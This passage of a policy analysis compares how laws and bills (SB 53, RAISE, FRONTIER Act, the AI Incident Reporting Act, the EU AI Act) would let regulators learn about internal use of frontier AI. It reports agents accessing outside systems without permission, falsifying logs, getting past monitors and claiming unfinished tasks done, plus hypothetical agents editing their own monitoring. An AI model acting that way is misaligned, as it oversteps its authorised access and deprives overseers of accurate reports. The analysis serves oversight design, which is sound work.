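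Anthropic could name the exact day internal use began, and it carried out what it calls an "alignment assessment before internal deployment". OpenAI paused internal deployment of its long-running model and later restored access to it. At least these two companies therefore have some central control over who can use a new model, and a notice could be due when they first exercise that control.

Later growth is harder to cover, but a law can divide it into steps. For example, it could require a company to file a notice each time the number of staff with access to a model doubles from a starting figure of 25. A company would have filed seven times by the time 3,200 people had access. Variants with the same abilities and permissions could share one notice. These thresholds would be arbitrary, and a company could stop just short of one, but it would know whether it had crossed one, which it couldn't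 know for certain if the law referred only to "extensive" use.

### Would notice become a licence?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the White House was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He was criticising the federal framework for testing models before release, but his objection could also apply to a duty to give notice of internal use.

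A company that wants government contracts, or fears an investigation, may be reluctant to go ahead with a plan that officials dislike, even if the plan is legal. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". An informal licence of this kind is in one respect worse than a formal one, which usually comes with published criteria and a right of appeal, because a company that gives in to a hint has no decision to appeal against. R Street and others signed the September letter asking for the framework to be published.

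The executive order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This settles the legal question about the order but does not address informal pressure.

A better reply is that the strength of Thierer's objection depends on what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. With prior notice alone, the company starts on the planned date. If approval is required, it has to keep waiting. A standstill lets the company start when the period ends, but if officials can extend it by repeatedly asking for more information, a 30-day wait can become indefinite. The objection is therefore strong against approval and open-ended standstills, but fairly weak against a notice that gives officials no power to delay anything.

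Lawmakers could reduce the danger by fixing the length of the standstill, allowing at most one extension, and requiring the government to justify any order to stop. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already have time limits, a hearing and court review. A federal official could lawfully restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders, and so could not lawfully use a notice as an unofficial veto on those grounds.

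Informal pressure would still be harder to detect for an internal rollout than for a release. Customers and investors notice when a company delays a product, but they would not know that it had held back an internal agent after a call from an official. The regulator could make such pressure easier to detect by publishing how many notices it received, how long each review took and how often companies changed their plans afterwards, without naming any model.

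## Reports of incidents during internal use

Incident reports are meant to cover failures that appear only once staff are using a model, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. A notice filed before the rollout cannot describe these failures. But an agent can misbehave inside a company without affecting a customer or injuring anyone, so lawmakers have to decide whether the misbehaviour alone is worth reporting.

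### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
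- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can happen without harm to anyone, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. It also gives the company considerable room to judge whether deception makes a catastrophe more likely. If an agent falsified a log to hide a failed task, for example, the company could decide that the risk had not increased.

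If a foreign state's hackers copied the weights of an unreleased model, the company would not have to report the theft to California unless somebody was hurt. This is odd, because the risk of theft is one of the main reasons researchers want regulators to know about such models.

New York started with a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the earlier text as covering theft of weights, critical failures of a company's controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Each counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's four categories. Governor Hochul signed the change on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes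 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Kwon and Casper note that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, so it can cover the period before release. But the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Bad behaviour without such a consequence would usually not count.

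The federal FRONTIER Act would keep California's four categories of incident but would no longer require theft or loss of control to have caused injury. Three of the four would then require no harm, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company would have to decide whether the phrase covers a case in which an agent ignored its instructions for ten minutes before an engineer stopped it.

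### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 25 June 2026 that goes much further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report dangerous behaviour and abilities to the Secretary of Commerce, even if no harm had resulted. Moran wants the government to have the information it needs to act quickly when a highly capable system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

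Because the bill sets no threshold for revenue or computing power, it could cover a laboratory that sells nothing. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks, giving particular weight to what the models can do.

The broadest category covers behaviour that indicates a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access to systems, whether or not it succeeds. A company may leave out behaviour seen during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour and was its sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The last condition makes this exemption narrower than California's.

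Other categories cover the theft or serious attempted theft of model weights, and model abilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. A test result showing such abilities could therefore require a report before anyone had used the model for real work.

The category for automated AI research applies when a model has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up AI development, and the company believes the implications could be serious. Staff normally tell an agent what to work on, so if giving it a task counts as prompting, the category would exclude most automated research, however much of it the agent did.

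The bill also requires companies to report near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely but was prevented by something other than the company's safeguards, such as luck or a user's lack of skill. For example, an employee might get usable instructions for a weapon from a version of the model that does not refuse requests, but lack the ability to follow them. If the company's own filter had blocked the instructions, the event would not count as a near miss. This excludes many routine successes of the safeguards, but the regulator would also learn less about how often they are needed.

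To encourage candour, the bill would prevent governments from using the reported information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. They could still use it to enforce the reporting duty, or to deal with a danger to national security or public safety. But if ten reports showed that the same monitor kept failing, officials who wanted to order a repair would have to argue that they were preventing a danger rather than regulating the company.

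Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a voluntary national hub for incident reports in *Message Incoming*. They asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous ability in its model would tell the government or just fix the problem before release. Under Moran's bill, failing to report could cost a company up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

In Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network praises the bill for giving the government a view of dangerous abilities without dictating how companies innovate. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, with Moran as its only sponsor, and shows no progress beyond its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

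### When the deadline starts to run

| Measure | Behaviour that caused no harm | Near misses | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate category | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | No separate category | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly not covered | No separate category | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
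| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Covered | Covered if something other than the company's safeguards prevented the harm | 7 days after knowledge or a reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Theft of weights, loss of control, and deception as in SB 53 | No separate category | 72 hours after facts that support a reasonable belief |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours. That report goes to a suitable authority, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that supervises AI. Moran's bill would leave the Secretary to set a faster deadline for urgent cases.

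The date from which a reporting deadline is counted can matter as much as the number of days allowed. California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean noticing the event or realising that it meets the legal definition. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also counts from when a company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the company can hardly avoid the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion.

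Suppose engineers learn on 3 March 2027 that an agent has probably been deceiving their monitors, and the company's lawyers decide on 12 March that this was a critical safety incident. New York's report is due on 6 March. California's is due on 18 March if discovery means the engineers' finding, or on 27 March if it means the lawyers' decision.

*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the federal deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, to 72 hours in the July bill. Early reports will often be incomplete. Both state laws allow, but do not require, a company to amend its report when it learns more. Moran's bill would require supplementary reports as material information became available.

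The state reports are also short. A company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The last item will at least let officials separate internal incidents from those involving customers. Moran's bill would require more about causes and failed safeguards, but it does not list internal use among the required contents.

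### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, and apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The table assumes that the agent was running inside OpenAI on a frontier model. It gives each deadline as a range because OpenAI could have learned of the event on any day in August.

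| Rule | Would the event have qualified? | When a report would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 16 August to 15 September |
| RAISE, had it been in force | Probably not | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | 16 August to 15 September at the latest |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, had it been law | Yes, if Commerce had designated the model | 8 August to 7 September |
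| FRONTIER Act, had it been law | Arguably, as a loss of control | 4 August to 3 September |

The obstacle under the two state laws is their definition of a reportable incident. Opening the files caused no known injury, and entering another organisation's portal is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. If the agent had disguised its actions to get past OpenAI's monitoring, the fourth category might apply, but only if the deception also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

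Location is less of an obstacle in California because SB 53 does not expressly limit its reach to the state and may apply to conduct elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. RAISE depends on the model's connection to New York, so the location of the Medicare portal would not determine whether it applies. In the EU, the clearest ground for reporting would be a breach of fundamental rights, but the definition refers to obligations under EU law, which would not normally protect Australian patients' files on an Australian portal.

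Moran's bill fits the event best, because it lists unauthorised access to a system and does not require harm. The evaluation exemption would probably not apply unless OpenAI had designed a test to provoke exactly this behaviour. OpenAI's disclosure to Australia came at least three days after the last possible deadline under the bill, but it would have met a 15-day deadline if the company had learned of the event on or after 26 August.

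None of the American measures would have required anyone to tell Australia, so a regulator in Washington could have received a prompt report without the owner of the files knowing about the incident. California may pass incident reports to its own legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government. Moran's bill lets Commerce share them with other federal agencies. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", might be broad enough to include a foreign government, but sharing would be optional.

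More general American disclosure rules have different aims and may not cover an agent's unauthorised access. CNA explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, and that state laws require notice when certain personal data is exposed.

Even a very short reporting deadline would have left a long delay, because between 44 and 74 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Replacing a 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one would have shortened the delay by 12 days. Better monitoring could have shortened it far more, but none of these deadlines starts until the company knows or believes that something has happened, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may have less to report.

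### Incidents without a denominator

Incident reports also don't cover ordinary use. If a company's agents had written half of the training code without supervision and nothing had visibly gone wrong, an official could read every report from the company and not learn of it. The quarterly summaries are supposed to cover such risks.

The number of incidents can mislead as well. The following figures are invented:

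| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in a quarter | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents reported | 12 | 3 |
| Share of incidents that the company detects | 80% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 15 | 15 |
| Actual incidents per million runs | 15 | 300 |

Company A reports four times as many incidents, but its agents misbehave one-twentieth as often. It looks worse mainly because of its monitoring. An official could correct for the number of runs if companies had to report it, but none of these incident rules expressly requires that. The share of incidents that go undetected is much harder to estimate, even with planted tests like those in the specimen report.

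Outsiders sometimes notice what a company has missed, as Hugging Face did in July. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all provide a way for the public to report incidents, and a draft bill from Anthropic would require outside evaluators to report within 72 hours. Public reports will rarely help with failures that stay inside the company.

The public will see even less than the regulator. From January 2027, California must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from 2028. These reports could show that incidents are becoming more common, but they probably won't show whether this is because agents are misbehaving more often or because companies are running more agents.

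### Who should do the sorting?

A broad definition of an incident could give officials more reports than they can read. Coding agents try passwords they come across, work around blocked commands and claim to have finished tasks they have not. Many such events are trivial, but under Moran's bill some could count as attempts to gain unauthorised access or deceive an operator. If five developers each ran 100,000 agent jobs a day, and one job in 10,000 produced a reportable event, the government would receive 50 reports a day, or 18,250 a year. At an hour each, reading them would occupy about 11 full-time officials. A serious warning could easily go unnoticed.

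The objection is a strong argument against requiring a separate report for every minor attempt, but a weaker one for California's narrow definition. Under that definition, the company still has to sort incidents by deciding whether an agent's deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company thinks it did not, it sends no report, so the regulator cannot check the incident.

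Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk. Some existing measures already partly address triage. The EU's deadlines depend on severity. Moran's bill directs the Secretary to describe the reportable categories clearly and avoid duplication and undue burden, and it requires urgent cases to reach congressional leaders within 48 hours. California and New York, by contrast, must review every incident report a developer submits, which is manageable only while there are few reports.

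A regulator could define incidents broadly and require two kinds of report. Companies would report serious events individually within days, including any in which an agent reached an outside system or got past a monitor. They would report minor attempts as quarterly totals, by type, along with the number of agent runs and a random sample of the records. Officials could use the number of runs to calculate how often attempts occur, and the sample to check whether a company was classing serious events as minor. OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare case individually, even if it considered the files harmless, because the agent reached an outside system.

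## Demands for documents and model access

If a company files a short report that an AI agent entered another organisation's portal, an official will want to see the agent's logs, its permissions and perhaps the model itself. California and New York do not require companies to attach any of these to their incident reports or quarterly summaries. A power to demand documents or model access would let the official, rather than the company, choose the evidence.

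The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the EU AI Act both provide for such demands. They differ in what has to happen before officials can ask, what they can ask for, how a company can object, and what penalties it faces for refusing or lying.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a seven-year testing programme. Developers would have to provide, on request, the materials "necessary to carry out the program", such as a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and design.

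The department could ask for these without an incident, a planned release or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The examples all describe the system itself, not what staff use it for or allow it to do. But the list is open-ended, and the programme has to measure how likely a system is to deceive its operators or escape their control. Records of an agent's ordinary work would be some of the best evidence of this, so the department could arguably demand them too.

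The bill sets no deadline for answering a request and gives companies no procedure for contesting or narrowing one. A company could presumably ask a court to rule that the programme did not need the material, but if it lost, it would owe a fine of at least $1 million for each day it had refused. The bill has no separate penalty for a false answer, but knowingly deceiving a federal agency about something material is already a crime.

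The bill's daily fine applies to any developer that refuses to take part in the programme or to answer a request, including one whose systems never leave the company. Such a developer would therefore have a strong incentive to comply once the department knew it existed. Kwon and Casper write that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay internal, but this is true only of its ban on deployment.

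### Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's powers increase in stages, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

1. Under Article 91, the AI Office asks a provider for documents and other information about its compliance.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access to the model and appoint outside experts to test it.
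3. Under Article 93, the office can require the provider to comply or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the second or third stage. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action.

An Article 91 request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company therefore knows from the start why the office is asking. The American bill does not guarantee this.

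Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), model access can cover a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and alter its state while it runs. It can include every level of access that the company's own employees have. This matters for internal deployment because staff may use versions that never refuse a request, and an evaluator who saw only the customers' version would learn little about those. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

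A company can ask for a longer deadline if it gives reasons, and can object that an outside expert is not independent. Its main protections come later, when the Commission is considering a fine. The company then receives the preliminary findings, can see the Commission's file, and has at least 21 days to send a reply of up to 50 pages. It can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU's procedure is fairer to companies than the American bill's, but it is probably slower. The AI Office normally has to ask for documents, read them and find them inadequate before it can test a model, and an internal model could change a lot in that time.

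### The requests of August 2026

The EU's AI Office had to rely on cooperation until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave the EU access to Mythos only in June, after months of requests.

It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety obligations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the subjects to Euractiv, which published them in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*:

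- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

She did not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

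The requests had limited force. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer, but that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. A company could therefore ignore the first letter and risk little beyond a loss of goodwill. A misleading reply is riskier than no reply, because the first letter includes a warning about fines for misleading replies.

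On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

### Do the requests reach internal models?

None of the subjects Virkkunen described directly concerns internal use. A company could explain how it guards its weights, works with evaluators and monitors customers without mentioning that an unreleased agent writes its training code. The question about theft comes closest, because the same security systems usually protect released and unreleased models, and a good answer would cover both.

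The office could ask about internal use directly, but Article 91 covers only information relevant to a provider's obligations under the Act. If those obligations do not extend to a model the company never releases, a request about it has no clear legal basis. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. She points out that, by OpenAI's account, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

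In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation covers the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office sent both companies requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The subjects of these requests closely match those of the August requests, so they may be the same letters.

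Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to argue that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

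The official's position is a sensible way to deal with an escape, but it would not help a regulator learn about internal deployment beforehand, because it gives the Commission a reason to ask questions only after a model has harmed someone outside the company. If an agent sabotaged its own developer's safety tests, the Commission would have no such reason, since nothing would have escaped. The official was also talking about testing, not everyday internal use, which Pistillo's reading of "own use" could cover. The AI Office has not publicly tested that reading in a dispute over a purely internal model.

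Even if the office could demand evidence about such a model, its strongest remedies are meant for products. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, after the incidents, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models. A recall would achieve nothing if the model had never left the company, so the office would have to rely on its power to require safeguards, backed by fines.

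American authorities are investigating some of the same events under more general laws. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Axios, that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents, as part of an investigation into possible harm to consumers. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The investigation and the lawsuit could both uncover documents about internal models, but each began after outsiders had learned of an incident.

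### The Defense Production Act

The federal government may be able to demand information from AI developers without a new statute. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct industry for the national defence. Title VII lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses this power to survey the defence industry, and relied on it when it proposed a reporting rule for AI developers in 2024.

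Companies must answer these surveys, and wilfully refusing is a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, although an individual can also go to prison for up to a year. The Act limits when the government can disclose answers that a company asks it to keep confidential.

The dispute is about which questions the government can ask. Title VII allows it to collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act. On a broad reading, this includes what the most capable models can do and how well companies guard them, because the armed forces depend on AI and an enemy could steal the models. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model could attack.

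Critics of President Biden's order answered that Congress wrote the Act to ensure the country could produce what it needed in an emergency, but officials were using it to supervise a new technology. This objection is weaker against a single survey of whether foreign spies could steal model weights, which is close to what the bureau has always done. It is stronger against a permanent duty to report every quarter on whether agents deceive their supervisors, because that looks much more like safety regulation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have not deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the bureau would have to persuade a judge that the Act covers questions of this kind.

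Some supporters seem to accept a limit on the use of Title VII. In a letter to President Trump in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed compulsory reports under it, but only on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, where the connection with defence is clear. The group listed automated AI research and "high impact internal deployment" separately, as further subjects that a pre-release review might cover. It also asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute, because the next president could easily reverse an order.

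Title VII would therefore be most useful for finding out what internal models can do and how well companies protect them. It would be a less secure basis for asking how staff use the models. Like most of the Act, it also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

### Telling the regulator what to ask for

Kwon and Casper point out that a power to demand information is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know what to request. An official with no inside knowledge might ask a company how it monitors its agents, and would probably receive a policy document.

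Suppose an engineer tells an official that one agent has been able to edit its own monitoring software since March. The official can then ask for that agent's permissions since March, every change it made to the software, and the names of the people who approved them. The company cannot easily answer with a general assurance, and a false answer would be riskier because the official already knows part of the truth.

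SB 53 protects some of the people who could provide such a tip. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as Kwon and Casper quote it. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

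The definition leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a problem. An engineer who maintains training code may be the first to see an agent hiding its actions, but may not be responsible for assessing risk. California's general employment law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but an agent can behave in worrying ways without its developer breaking any law. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in RAISE.

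The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors whatever their job. It would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, even if the company had not broken the law. People could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. The bill would fill most of the gap in SB 53. It would also help federal officials even if they gained no new power to demand documents, because they could pass tips to an agency that already has that power.

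Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened its own whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

### What a refusal would cost

These measures set very different fines, and they also differ in how they treat a company without customers. The table covers a case in which a company withholds information for 100 days and a regulator then proves a violation. SB 53 grants no comparable power to demand documents, so its row covers a required report that the company did not send.

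| Measure | Company with yearly turnover of 20 billion (dollars or euros) | Company with no turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $100 million | At least $100 million |
| EU AI Act | Up to €600 million | Up to €15 million |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No penalty, because penalties apply only to large developers |
| Defense Production Act | Up to $10,000, and up to a year in prison for an individual | Same |

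The EU figures are based on the maximum fine described by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing a request, 1% or €7.5 million. But Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists refusal among the breaches that carry the 3% maximum. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation, even if the company has done nothing else wrong.

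A fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter a company that spends billions on computing. If the company expected a document to cause an investigation or delay a model, it might rationally withhold the document and pay the fine. SB 53's penalties could add up if the state counted many violations, and a public lawsuit would damage the company's reputation, but neither is certain. The American bill's daily fine gives a company a reason to answer quickly, but it would be harsh on a company that honestly disagreed with the department, since the bill provides no way to settle disagreements.

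### Who would read the answers?

A regulator that demands a model's weights, code and logs needs people who can examine them. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before its enforcement powers began. Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

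Forty people could read written answers from a handful of frontier developers, but they could not easily repeat METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack at several companies at once, because that one incident produced so much material. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI recommends concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). This would also be the best way for a small staff to oversee internal deployment, because these companies have the most capable unreleased models.

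In the United States, expertise and legal authority are mostly in different agencies. CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but it depends on the companies' consent. California's Office of Emergency Services has legal authority under SB 53, but its main work is preparing for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. New York put its new AI office in a department that supervises banks and insurers, so the office starts with experience of examining companies but not models. The office can charge developers for its costs, which should make it easier to hire specialists than if it had to compete for state funding.

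Outside experts could help, and the EU's rules provide for them. But when the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or another provider in at least the previous 12 months. The people who know most about internal models often learned about them by working with developers, so the Commission might have to choose between an evaluator who has recently worked for the industry and one who has never seen an internal model.

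## On-site inspection and embedded evaluators

When an official demands records of an AI agent's permissions, the company compiles a file. An on-site inspector can instead ask an engineer to open the permission system and show its current settings. Both might learn the same thing, but the inspector does not have to trust whoever compiled the file and can ask about anything odd immediately. Inspection is also the most intrusive of the five information powers, because it brings outsiders into contact with a company's staff and secrets.

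The term "on-site" is slightly misleading here, because models run in data centres that may be hundreds of miles from the engineers, and most of the evidence is in software. An inspector needs read access to the company's logs and settings at least as much as a desk in its office.

### What an inspector can find out

The invented company in the specimen report claimed that six people could reach its model's weights. Access logs would show which accounts had opened them, including those belonging to automated systems. The company could be wrong even if it made the claim in good faith, because the permission settings might differ from the policy. For example, people may keep their old access when they change jobs, or an engineer may give an agent broad permissions for an afternoon and forget to withdraw them.

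The same company reported that people had examined 3,000 of its agent's changes to the training code. Suppose the reviewers approved 10% of these changes without reading them. If an inspector picked 30 reviews at random and asked the reviewers to explain what they had checked, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those approvals (1 − 0.9^30). This works only if the inspector picks the sample, since a company asked for 30 examples could send its 30 best.

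A regulator who relies on a company's reports knows only about the unreleased models that the company mentions. An on-site inspector could compare the company's list of models with the jobs running on its computing clusters and ask about any job that doesn't match any of them.

Interviews would also reach the engineers whom SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover. An engineer who might never contact the state might well answer an inspector's direct question, but would still need legal protection for doing so. Staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which alarms everyone ignores.

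Outsiders can get some of this evidence without visiting. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its risk report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions in its staff survey on model use. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report. This is much more than SB 53 requires, but Anthropic selected the material. An inspector could have asked to speak to the staff who answered the survey.

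### Three forms of inspection

Proposals for inspection differ in who does it and how long they stay:

- Government inspectors are officials with a legal right to enter. Some visit, and others, known as resident inspectors, have a permanent office at the site.
- Independent auditors are private firms that visit at intervals, check the company against a standard, and write a report.
- Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer, with continuing access to models, staff and records.

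How long inspectors stay matters because internal systems change quickly. Suppose a company mistakenly gives an agent permission to alter its own monitoring software, and nobody notices for 20 days. An auditor who checks current settings on one day a year has about a 5% chance (20 ÷ 365) of arriving while the permission is active. With a visit every six months, the chance is about 11%. An embedded evaluator would be there for all 20 days, but might not check the agent's permissions.

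Auditors can partly make up for this by reading old logs, if the company keeps them and they are accurate. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their records, so an auditor would need to compare logs from more than one system. Kwon and Casper argue more generally that no single checkpoint, including a periodic audit, captures the combined risk when an AI system can call on other systems, change their code and start training runs.

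The closest public example of an embedded evaluator is David Rein, who spent three weeks testing at Anthropic. METR reports that an Anthropic employee initiated the collaboration.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets its power to inspect from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and normally assigns at least two to each plant. Its regulations require each plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and immediate access to the site, equivalent to that of regular employees. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

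The NRC's resident inspectors walk around the plant, watch tests, read operators' logs and talk to staff. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects that need more expertise. Federal law protects workers who raise safety concerns with the commission. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, traditionally to seven years, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they oversee.

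This system can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the plant had resident inspectors.

### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has even broader power. By statute, its examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC examines most banks on site every 12 to 18 months and assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest.

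In 2012, about 65 OCC examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve had its own team there. The bank nevertheless lost about $6 billion that year on derivatives trades by its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important information about this trading from its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not followed up on the omissions. The examiners had the legal power to ask for the missing information, but they did not realise how much they needed it.

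Banks pay regular fees that fund the OCC, and nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the NRC's costs. But the regulators hire the inspectors and decide where to send them, so an inspector who writes a harsh report does not risk losing a client. Several AI proposals would have the developer both pay the assessor and choose it, which is a greater threat to independence.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

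Nuclear plants need a licence and banks need a charter, and both accept inspection as a condition of operating. AI developers don't need a licence or charter of this kind, so Congress would have to create a new right of entry for inspectors. Even then, inspectors might need a warrant if a company refused to admit them.

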